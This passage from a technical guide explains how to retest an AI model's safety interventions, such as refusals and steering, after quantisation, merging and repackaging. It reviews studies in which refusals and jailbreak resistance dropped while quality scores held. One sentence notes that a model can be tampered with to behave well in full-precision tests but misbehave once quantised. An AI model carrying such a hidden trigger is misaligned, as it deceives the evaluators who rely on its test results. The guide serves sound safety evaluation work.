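The hook also has to return the edited stream in the form vLLM uses. If it replaces m with the whole edited sum and leaves x unchanged, the next layer adds x a second time. In mixture-of-experts layers, Vitenko's hook runs after the program has combined the experts' outputs.

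Optimisations can cause further errors. If a program replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, hook code outside the recording doesn't run. With prefix caching, a steered request could reuse calculations from an unsteered one.

To revalidate a hook, a tester can give the research code and the serving program the same tokens and record the full stream just before and after the edit. The difference between before and after should be the intended change at the intended positions and zero elsewhere. Vitenko's audits confirmed that VERS acted at the right tokens. Vitenko also compared the steered model only with an unsteered model run in the same code, so differences between programs couldn't be mistaken for effects of steering.

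### Tracing a difference to its cause

| Part | How a fault may show | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Behaviour changes in chat but not on plain text | Compare the rendered prompts character by character |
| Special tokens | Scores drop in one program | Compare the token numbers at the start and end of the prompt |
| Tokenizer revision | A hook acts in the wrong places or never | Tokenise the same text with both versions |
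| Default system prompt | Only users who send no system prompt see a change | Render a conversation without one |
| Sampling settings | Answers stop early or vary more between runs | Log the settings the program applied, including defaults |
| Conversion tool | The model loads normally but loses a trained behaviour or format | Compare the stored weights with those used in the last training test |
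| Quantiser settings | A modified model differs from its original in unrelated ways | Quantise both with the same tool and settings |
| Numerical kernels | Scattered answers change in both directions | Compare logits on identical tokens |

Testers save work by checking the steps in the order they run, because an early difference can cause all the later ones. If the token IDs differ, comparing logits reveals little about the kernels. If the tokens and stored weights match but the logits differ by more than rounding can explain, the likely cause is the program's implementation of the model. If the logits match but the answers still differ, the tester should check the sampling settings and anything that edits the text afterwards.

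## Whether ordinary quality scores can replace retesting

People who quantise a model usually check its perplexity, its accuracy on a general benchmark or a judge's rating of its answers. Even if those scores barely change, trained behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, may have changed, so it is risky not to retest them.

The results for edited facts are one reason to doubt that ordinary quality scores can replace retesting. AWQ preserved far more of Kolbeinsson and colleagues' LoRA edits than GPTQ did, although the two 4-bit copies had almost the same MMLU scores.

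### How an average can hide a change

Testers often measure perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which contain no harmful requests. Even on text that contains refusals, averaging over tokens can hide a change in whether the model refuses. Suppose that after a harmful request, a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that starts a refusal and 0.4 to one that starts an answer, and quantisation swaps the two probabilities. With greedy decoding, the model now answers instead of refusing. But on a 200-token refusal, the loss rises by 0.41 nats on the first token and stays the same on the rest, so the average loss rises by only 0.002 nats per token and perplexity by 0.2%.

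Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out in reward models, which score two responses to decide which is better. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit GPTQ quantisation changed 7.7% of one reward model's decisions but lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 points, because 73 of the 229 changes corrected a wrong decision.

Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers can cancel out in a bias score too. Some questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, give too little information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the score for these questions as the share of answers that name a group, multiplied by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions and splits the other 20 evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. It scores 0. If the quantised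 model answers "unknown" to only 40 and splits the other 60 evenly, it still scores 0, although it guesses three times as often.

Quantisation also affects some decisions far more than others. *QuantiBias* (2026) explains this with margins, which measure how strongly a model prefers one response to another. If quantisation adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 3σ gives a 0.1% chance of flipping, while a margin of 0.5σ gives 31%. The score on a benchmark of mostly clear decisions would hardly change, even if many close decisions flipped.

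For one of their models, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that questions on which the unquantised model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16% of the set but accounted for 86% of the answers that changed in NVFP4 and 90% in Q4_K_M. High confidence didn't guarantee a stable answer, since NVFP4 also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers with a probability of at least 0.9.

*QuantiBias* argues that refusals of openly harmful requests survive because they have wide margins. An intervention that only just changes a model's preferred answer would have a narrow margin.

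### A direct test of the shortcut

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) sets two conditions for using a quality score in place of safety tests. The score's relationship with safety must be stable across model families and quantisation methods, and relying on the score must not lead to approving copies that have become less safe.

The test covered 51 combinations of model and format. It used six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, with GGUF files at seven levels of precision and 11 copies quantised to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The quality measures were coherence and two scores of similarity to a reference text, BERTScore and ROUGE-L. The safety tests covered refusal, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness and bias.

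Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, including 7 of the 11 in AWQ or GPTQ:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
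| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

BERTScore rose by more than 3 points in the three copies whose refusals fell the most. A tester who investigated any change in the score of more than 2 points, up or down, would have caught those three and the Qwen copy. The other five would still have passed, although their refusals fell by 12 to 23 points.

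The refusal losses depend partly on the scoring method. Kadadekar also gives refusal rates from a judge model. By that measure, no Q3_K_S copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would not count as a hidden danger. The largest change for a GPTQ copy was 51 points instead of 68. Kadadekar reports that relabelling with a second judge model changed none of the classifications.

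The quality scores also failed the condition of a stable relationship with safety. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways. In every pairing, the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. But if the direction in each of six models were a coin toss, about 97% of pairings would be mixed, so the result doesn't show that the relationship really reverses between models. It also gives no support for using quality as a proxy for safety.

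Measuring the model's internal refusal direction didn't help either, because its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every quantised copy Kadadekar checked, including the dangerous ones.

Kadadekar built a screening index from changes in how the model words its refusals. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and put 23 of the 45 quantised copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the cut-off using these same copies. The index also needs the model's replies to harmful requests, so using it requires much of the work of a safety test.

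### Perplexity and likelihood

Other studies, unlike Kadadekar's, used perplexity as a quality measure. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters while storing the cache of earlier tokens in fewer bits. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared several 4-bit copies of the same models. The quality measure was how much worse each copy predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts, in nats per token. Kaya then tested Qwen2.5-3B with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer already written for it, and Llama-3.2-3B with 400 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies in percentage points, as scored by a judge model:

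| Copy | Qwen: extra loss | Qwen: change | Llama: extra loss | Llama: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, rounding to nearest | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

On Qwen, the copy that lost the most quality showed almost no change in behaviour. On Llama, AWQ and rounding to nearest reduced quality by nearly the same amount, but only rounding to nearest clearly changed the model's compliance.

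Kaya also made artificial copies of both models to test whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise gave changes that averaged close to zero. Halving the real error on Llama reduced the extra loss to 0.005 nats, which a perplexity check would probably miss, but the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was still 5.8 points lower. So the direction of the change depended on the pattern of rounding errors, which a measure of their overall size doesn't capture.

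### Why studies disagree about the harm

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion, that standard quantisation is "usually safety-neutral". They tested nine models at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, at six sampling temperatures. Six judge models scored about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) was no higher in the 4-bit copy than in the original. The clearest increase was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

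Yet three of Kadadekar's five AWQ copies were hidden dangers. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Kadadekar's largest losses were in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, both small models, and Prasad and Pal also found the clearest harm in a small model with weak safeguards.

A quantiser's ranking can also change from one model to another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared three 4-bit methods on 1,067 difficult safety questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, QUIK kept the share of safe answers at 93%, while AWQ lowered it to 90%. On Mistral-7B, AWQ lowered the share from 85% to 83%, while QUIK lowered it to 76%.

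Even the same model and quantisation method can give conflicting results. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 points less often, whereas Kaya's showed no significant change. Their GPTQ copies changed in opposite directions, with Kadadekar's refusing less and Kaya's complying less. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and they probably quantised with different software. Their results agree better on llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format. Kaya found no significant change in either model tested, and Kadadekar's judge scores changed by at most 2.7 points across six models.

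A lower refusal score does not necessarily mean higher attack success, because a model that stops refusing may produce nonsense instead of harmful advice. Kharinaev and colleagues' human raters counted unsafe and faulty replies separately. In a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies fell by 11.8 points, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and faulty ones by 5.6, so only about half of the loss was a rise in harmful answers.

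Lower attack success isn't always an improvement. Kaya's Llama copy that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused harmless requests written in a similar style 5.7 points more often. This copy would score as safer on Prasad and Pal's main measure.

Judges can also disagree about the size of an effect. For the 4-bit Qwen copy made by rounding to nearest, Kaya measured a rise in harmful replies of 6.2 points using a judge model and 19.4 points using human labels. The human estimate has a wide interval, from 6 to 33 points, and Kaya was the only labeller. Much of the disagreement came from answers that the 128-token limit cut off just as the model began to comply.

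### Other languages and social bias

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, gave three models the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows how much 4-bit quantisation changed the share of safe replies, in percentage points:

| Model | Quantiser | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
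| Gemma-7B | AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |

The losses were larger in Korean and Arabic in every row, so an English-only safety test would have missed most of them. But some of the decline may be a loss of language ability, because nonsensical or irrelevant replies don't count as safe here. The Llama GPTQ copy with the largest losses also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so a general accuracy test might have caught it.

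Al Hakim and colleagues' fairness results are mixed, although they conclude that quantisation consistently degrades fairness and safety. Gemma and Llama had lower overall fairness scores after quantisation, but many of the quantised Qwen copies scored higher than the original. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found no increase in stereotypes at three model sizes, although one of its tests was so small that it could detect only a large effect. It did find that the 8-billion-parameter model gave less varied content and that the larger models' writing style shifted.

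### Quantising to preserve safety behaviour

Alignment-aware quantisation is a way of choosing rounded weights that is meant to preserve the model's safety behaviour. In *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) apply it to models with 4-bit weights and activations. Their method, AAQ, transforms the weights so that they round differently but the full-precision output stays the same.

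To choose the transformation, AAQ compares the quantised model's next-token probabilities with those of the safety-trained model and of its pretrained version, from before that training. It minimises

(distance from the safety-trained model) − α × (distance from the pretrained model).

The first distance covers the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most likely. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the two full-precision models differ most. The method needs only general calibration text, not special safety data.

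On Llama-3.1-8B, quantisation lowered SafetyBench accuracy from 62.6% to 60.1% with AAQ and to 57.5% with the best competing method. Perplexity was slightly worse with AAQ, at 8.41 compared with 8.29, so choosing the copy with the better perplexity would have meant accepting a lower safety score. AAQ's gains on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were under 1 point.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Wee and colleagues tried several values of α on the same Llama model and benchmark. The other values gave 58.1–59.0%, so the headline gain may be partly luck. SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% on it both before and after abliteration, although human raters judged 91% of the original model's replies safe and only 59% of the abliterated model's. However, Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B with harmful requests and report that it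 resisted them better with AAQ than with the other methods.

AAQ adds little computing time. Quantising Llama-2-7B took about 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 22 for the method it builds on, and the finished model is no slower. AAQ requires the pretrained version of the model. For other interventions, the unmodified model might serve the same purpose, but Wee and colleagues didn't test this.

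Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and quantise the rest to 4. Their main version protects 60% of the weights, so it averages 11.2 bits per weight. This makes it larger than an 8-bit copy, and their LLM.int8() copies already stayed within 3.6 points of the originals in all three languages.

The protected Llama model gave safe replies to 66% of the Korean requests, compared with 15% for the unquantised original. Preserving the original's behaviour can't explain a gain that large. Someone would need to check whether the protected model also refuses more harmless requests.

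### What a stable quality score allows

A very poor quality score is enough to reject a quantised copy, so it makes sense to run the quality tests first, since they take little compute. In Wee and colleagues' experiments, plain rounding and GPTQ with 4-bit activations raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 7 to more than 60, and safety accuracy collapsed too.

A stable score shows only that the copy still performs well on the kind of task the test contains. It doesn't justify skipping a test of refusal, fairness or an edited fact. No score in these studies met Kadadekar's two conditions. Kaya notes that someone can also tamper with a model so that it behaves well in full-precision tests but misbehaves once quantised.

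A moderate fall in quality doesn't prove that an intervention has failed. Bhandari and Wade could still steer Mistral's sentiment after NF4 quantisation sharply lowered its maths score.

Most of this evidence concerns safety behaviour that developers trained into models of up to 8 billion parameters. Smaller, later interventions have been tested less, but the edited-fact results don't suggest that quality scores are more reliable for them. Quantising to 8 bits instead of 4 reduces the risk. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests, though the judge's label still changed on 3–10% of individual prompts.

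## Retesting the final artifact

A stable quality score doesn't show that an intervention still works, so testers have to test the behaviour again in the files that users will run. For the adapter that stops a model from giving out drug doses, this means checking whether the model still refuses after it has been merged, quantised to 4 bits and packaged for another program.

The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step can make the later ones worthless. Fafuła had to collect 5,400 decisions again after finding a faulty template.

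### Fixing the files, the settings and the margin

The tester first copies every file in the artifact and computes each file's hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. Two people whose hashes match can be confident that they have the same files. A matching model name on a public hub isn't enough, because the owner can replace the files without changing the name.

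For a folder of PyTorch weights, the small files need hashes too, since they may hold the chat template, the tokenizer and the default sampling settings. A GGUF file usually contains the template and tokenizer, so one hash covers them along with the weights.

These hashes don't cover the program that runs the model, so the tester also records the program's version and launch command, the GPU, the batch size, the cache precision, the system prompt, the thinking mode and every sampling setting, including the defaults.

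Before running any tests, the tester writes down the test prompts, the scoring rule and the equivalence margin, because they could otherwise easily pick a margin that the model happens to pass. For *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, the researchers kept their predictions in a file that they only added to. Bhandari and Wade published a dated list of every departure from their plan.

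The margin has to be small compared with the intervention's effect. A margin of 2 points is reasonable if the adapter raises refusals by 70 points. If it raises them by only 4, a copy could lose half the effect and still pass.

### Checking the prompts and the scoring

Next, the tester renders every test prompt with the final template and compares the token IDs with those from the research setup. The check should cover each kind of conversation users will have, such as chats without a system prompt, with several turns or with tools. If the final artifact deliberately uses a new template, the IDs will differ. The tester should then run the packaged models with the new template and state that the comparison includes the template change.

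The scoring program also needs to be checked. In a study of consistency training, the program at first took each answer from the probabilities of the first output token. It looked for letters such as "B", but Llama often begins its answer with a bracket, as in "(B)". The program's result differed from the generated answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original Llama and on 19.7% after one kind of consistency training.

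The error was larger in the modified model, so subtracting one score from the other didn't remove it. The remaining error made it look as though training had increased the model's tendency to follow new kinds of cue. The researchers switched to scoring generated answers on their main test set and required at least 97% agreement from any quicker method. A scorer that works on the research model therefore still needs to be checked on the other versions.

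The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and using the same scoring criteria for every version. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. But a retest is meant to find out what users will get, so the packaged models should run with the users' settings.

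### Measuring run-to-run noise

The tester now runs the final artifact twice on the same prompts with the same settings and counts the answers that differ. Some may differ even with greedy decoding, because the program can batch requests differently and so add numbers in a different order.

Suppose two runs of the packaged model differ on 3% of prompts, and the packaged and research models differ on 5%. Much of that 5% would probably have appeared without any packaging. The research model needs a repeat run too, since its results may vary by a different amount between runs.

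If users will run the model with random sampling, the tester should collect several answers to each prompt and average their scores. Ten answers to each of 200 prompts give 2,000 outputs, but the sample still contains only 200 prompts. The extra answers improve the estimate of how the model handles those prompts but provide little information about how it would handle others.

NIST, the US standards institute, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common analyses can confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. It recommends explicit statistical models that estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each source, and demonstrated this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

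### Agreement and rates

The tester then runs the modified and unmodified models, each in research and packaged form, on the same prompts. If the test procedure also differed, its effect could not be separated from the effect of packaging. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) tested weight edits on GSM8K with two procedures, greedy decoding and five samples per question, and compared models only within the same procedure.

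An invented example shows why the results should include both the agreement rate and the rate of the behaviour. The two modified models each receive 1,000 requests for drug doses:

| | Packaged model refuses | Packaged model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Research model refuses | 875 | 25 |
| Research model answers | 25 | 75 |

Both models refuse 90% of the requests, but the packaged model answers 25 that the research model refused. If all 25 concern opioids, users face a danger that comparing the refusal rates would not reveal.

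The agreement rate alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show which way the responses changed. The models agree on 95% of the requests here, but they would also agree on 95% if all 50 changes had gone from a refusal to an answer, and the refusal rate would then have fallen to 85%. Publishing the four counts lets readers work out both rates.

Changes in individual answers do cancel out in practice. One method in the consistency-training study placed training cues at several positions in the prompt. With this method, the merged and unmerged versions of Gemma gave the same answer on 96.5–98.2% of 3,406 prompts, so about 60 to 120 answers changed. Yet the two rates of cue following, averaged over three training runs, moved by just 0.001.

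The tester should also compare side effects across the same four versions, such as refusals of harmless requests, lower accuracy on ordinary tasks, and outputs that are empty, repetitive or cut off. The tester should name these figures clearly. Shihab and colleagues report "retained performance", the edited model's score as a percentage of the original's, which ranged from 42.1% to 89.2%. This measures how much general ability remains after the edit, whereas the retained effect measures how much of the edit remains after packaging.

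### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the tester uses only 200 requests and 10 responses change. Seven requests that the research model refused now get an answer, and three change the other way, so the refusal rate falls by 2 points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 34% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

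That result doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.6, so the true loss could be more than twice the 2-point margin. A test with few prompts will usually find no significant difference, even if packaging has harmed the model.

In an equivalence test, the tester assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one for whether the loss could be as large as the margin and one for whether the gain could be. The versions pass both tests exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

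Bhandari and Wade's rule gives one of three verdicts:

- *Equivalent*: the whole interval lies within the margin.
- *Meaningfully worse*: the whole interval lies beyond the margin on the harmful side.
- *Inconclusive*: anything else.

The rule has no verdict for a clear improvement, so an interval entirely beyond the margin in the direction of improvement would count as inconclusive. A tester who expects packaging to help in some cases should add a verdict for improvement.

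A difference can be statistically significant and still unimportant. If 5% of answers changed across 20,000 prompts, a change of −0.5 points would be significant, but its 90% interval would run from about −0.8 to −0.2 points, well inside a margin of ±2 points. Someone who worries only about lost refusals can require only that the lower end of the interval stays above −2 points.

### How many prompts the test needs

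Let p₁₀ be the share of prompts that only the research model refuses and p₀₁ the share that only the packaged model refuses. The difference in refusal rates is d = p₀₁ − p₁₀, and the share of changed answers is q = p₀₁ + p₁₀. With n independent prompts, the 90% interval is approximately

d ± 1.645 × √((q − d²)/n).

If 5% of answers change and the changes cancel exactly, d is 0 and q is 0.05. The width then depends only on the number of prompts:

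| Prompts | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.026 | Inconclusive |
| 340 | ±0.020 | Just equivalent |
| 1,070 | ±0.011 | Equivalent |
| 3,406 | ±0.006 | Equivalent |

The minimum comes from setting the half-width equal to the margin, which gives n = 0.05 × (1.645/0.02)², or about 340.

A test with 340 prompts would still usually fail to show equivalence, because the changes rarely cancel exactly in a sample. Even if packaging causes no net change, the tester needs about 1,070 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Bhandari and Wade used 200 maths questions per condition. They calculated in advance that a test on a single model would have almost no chance of succeeding, so they planned to pool results across models. All six of their single-model results on sentiment steering were inconclusive.

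Testing both models on the same prompts takes far fewer prompts. If the tester gave each model different prompts and both refused 90% of them, each model would need about 1,220 prompts to estimate the difference in refusal rates to within ±0.02, instead of 340 shared prompts.

The formula fails when no answers change, because it gives an interval of zero width. With no changes in 200 prompts, the true share of changed answers could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

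The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which often isn't true. The 3,406 prompts in the consistency-training study came from 465 questions, each combined with different cues. If all the prompts from one question tended to change together, the test would be only about as informative as one with 465 independent prompts, and the interval would be nearer ±0.017 than ±0.006. For most of their intervals, the researchers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the result. They sampled whole questions, keeping each question's prompts together, to account for the relationship between those prompts. They also used the same samples for every model to keep the comparison paired.

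Some rates also use only part of a test set. The study's main measure of cue following counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue. For the trained cue, the original Gemma's rate was 0.490, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.59. The study's rule for merged adapters required the measured rates to differ by at most 0.02 but set no condition on the interval around the difference, so meeting the rule wouldn't have established statistical equivalence.

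### Why the retained effect needs more data

The retained effect combines four measured rates, so it has more sampling error than a comparison of two. Suppose packaging changes 5% of the modified model's answers and an unrelated 5% of the unmodified model's, with no net change in either. The variance doubles, and the tester needs about 680 prompts instead of 340 to measure the change in the effect to within 2 points. If packaging shifts both models' answers to the same prompts in the same direction, the changes partly cancel and the tester needs fewer prompts.

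Estimating the ratio takes far more data when the original effect is small. If an intervention has a 5-point effect, the tester would need about 10,800 prompts to measure the share retained to within 10 percentage points. These estimates assume that packaging preserves nearly all of the effect.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the ratio without a special formula. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all four answers to each prompt together, and recalculates the retained effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the results form the interval. If the original effect is close to zero in some draws, the ratio will vary widely, and the tester should instead report the difference between the two effects in points.

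A tester who requires a copy to pass tests of several behaviours doesn't need a stricter standard for each test, because one failure is enough to reject the copy. But each added test makes a sound copy more likely to be rejected. If a sound copy has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

If you search many comparisons for any sign of harm, some will look significant by chance. Shihab and colleagues corrected for this, and 18 of their 20 comparisons remained significant.

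### Finding the step at fault

If the final artifact fails, testing after each packaging step shows where the effect disappeared. These invented figures follow the drug-dose adapter:

| Version | Unmodified model refuses | Modified model refuses | Effect | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter beside the bf16 base | 20% | 90% | 70 points | 100% |
| Merged, bf16 | 20% | 87% | 67 points | 96% |
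| Merged, 4-bit | 24% | 52% | 28 points | 40% |
| Merged, 4-bit, final program and template | 35% | 61% | 26 points | 37% |

Most of the loss happens when the model is rounded to 4 bits. In the last row, the adapter contributes slightly less than before, even though the modified model's refusal rate rises from 52% to 61%. The unmodified model's rate rises by even more, perhaps because the final template contains a cautious system prompt.

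To confirm the cause, the tester can undo only the suspected step, in this case by running the 16-bit merged weights in the final program with the final template. If the effect returns, the tester should try a different quantiser or more bits. If it doesn't, something else is also at fault.

When there are many steps, starting in the middle is quicker. If the effect is still there halfway through, the fault is in the second half, and the tester can then test the middle of that half. Three tests are enough to find one faulty step among eight. This works only if a single step causes most of the loss. If every step removes a little, the tester has to measure them all.

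The usual way to make a 4-bit GGUF file produces a 16-bit one first. Testing the 16-bit file separates conversion faults from quantisation faults.

### Which changes need which tests

| Change | Check first | Then test |
|---|---|---|
| New template or default system prompt | Token IDs for every kind of conversation | Both packaged models, unless all the IDs match |
| Merging an adapter | Stored weights and logits | The modified model only, if the base keeps its format |
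| New quantiser, bit width or calibration text | Which layers the tool quantised, and perplexity to catch a broken copy | Both packaged models, including reworded prompts and other languages |
| New serving program or version | Token IDs, settings in force, logits and run-to-run noise | Both packaged models |
| Merging with another model | Whether the models share a base | Each parent, and the merged model with and without the intervention |
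| Further fine-tuning | Whether the scorer still reads the answers correctly | The modified and unmodified models after the same fine-tuning |

Further fine-tuning needs the most care, because it can change any behaviour. One study of consistency training included a retest for this case. The researchers froze the trained adapter, added a fresh one and trained it on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. They then repeated the original tests and calculated how much of the old cue following had returned.

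Fine-tuning can also change the original model's cue following, so they subtracted that change. The result equals 1 minus the retained effect. For example, if this measure showed that 30% of the original reduction in cue following had been reversed, the retained effect would be 70%. Their quick method of reading the first output token failed again after the fine-tuning, so they scored the generated answers.

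An earlier result still applies if the file hashes, token IDs, settings, program version and hardware are all the same, even if the files have been renamed or moved to another website. It also applies if the hashes differ only because someone repackaged the same weights, provided that every stored tensor and token ID matches.

If only the hardware has changed, a short repeat run can show whether the answers differ by more than the usual noise. A shared label such as "4-bit", or similar perplexity, is not enough to justify reusing one version's test result for another.

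Some results from an earlier test may be reusable after the artifact changes. A new quantised copy doesn't affect the two research models, so the tester needs to run only the two packaged ones if the prompts and scoring stay the same. A tester who saves the raw outputs can also correct a scoring fault later without running the models again, as Bhandari and Wade did.

### What official guidance asks for

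The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", so it wouldn't normally apply to someone who quantises a small open model at home.

Developers who sign the code commit to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose. The code's examples of triggers include training compute, development stage and user access, but not merging, quantisation or file conversion. Developers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

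The code gives developers a reason to consider packaging. Assessments should take account of the reasonably foreseeable system architecture, surrounding software and computing resources available when the model runs, because these can affect how well safety measures work. The developer has to judge whether an earlier result still applies to a particular packaged version.

According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that a model can be exempt from independent external evaluation if it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, a judgement based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Comparable scores would be weak evidence that a quantised copy is safe unless the benchmarks tested the safety behaviour itself. Kadadekar found copies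 whose quality scores held up while their refusals fell sharply.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft US guidance until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft and advises evaluators to match real-use conditions as far as practical, and to record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

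This advice suits a retest well, but the network's document mainly covers measuring capabilities. It excludes refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Most of the interventions discussed here need at least one of these.

### Linking a score to a model file

To reuse a result, a tester must know which model files were tested. A manifest is a small record that links a test score to those files and the training run that produced them.

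*SLAI T-Rex* (AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) gives a working example in which the team trained DeepSeek-V4 models further on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The team's records cover five stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning, conversion to Hugging Face format, deployment and evaluation.

At the end of each stage, the software writes a manifest with the file paths and settings it actually used and a link to the previous stage. It stores one copy beside the output and another in a central registry. The conversion manifest identifies the training run and checkpoint. When the serving program starts, it reads that manifest and writes a new one with the model's path, public name and network address. The evaluation program can then attach this history to the benchmark score.

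The team uses a model's public name and address to reach it, but doesn't take them as proof of which version is running, because several versions may use the same name over time. A score labelled only with the public name might belong to any of them.

The system also grades each link. An "exact manifest" link means that one stage read the record written by the previous stage. A "path match" means that two separate records give the same file location. If neither is available, the system marks the link as missing. The team has reserved another grade for links inferred from logs but does not use it yet.

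The evaluation program still runs normally without a deployment manifest, so people can produce scores that nobody can trace automatically. The team's description of the manifests lists identifiers and paths but no file hashes. If someone replaced the weights but kept the same path, the path would still match. Adding the hash of every file would expose the replacement.

### What hashes and attestation prove

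Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that the model in them behaves well, since the hashes of two copies of a faulty 4-bit file also match. Different hashes don't prove that two models behave differently, because changing one character in a file's description also changes its hash.

Hashes also can't show which file a hosted service is running, since users never see the files. The provider could publish the hash of the tested model and serve a different one. Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* why a signed log doesn't solve this problem. The signature shows that the log came from software holding a certain key, but that software also recorded which model it ran, and the signature doesn't show that the record is true.

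Hardware attestation adds evidence that the provider's software can't easily alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public agencies that use a language model to score grant applications. The model runs in an isolated part of the processor that even the operating system can't read. The processor computes hashes of the model, prompt template, scoring rules and program as they load. It signs the hashes together with a new number from the person checking, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. That person compares the hashes with a published list of approved ones.

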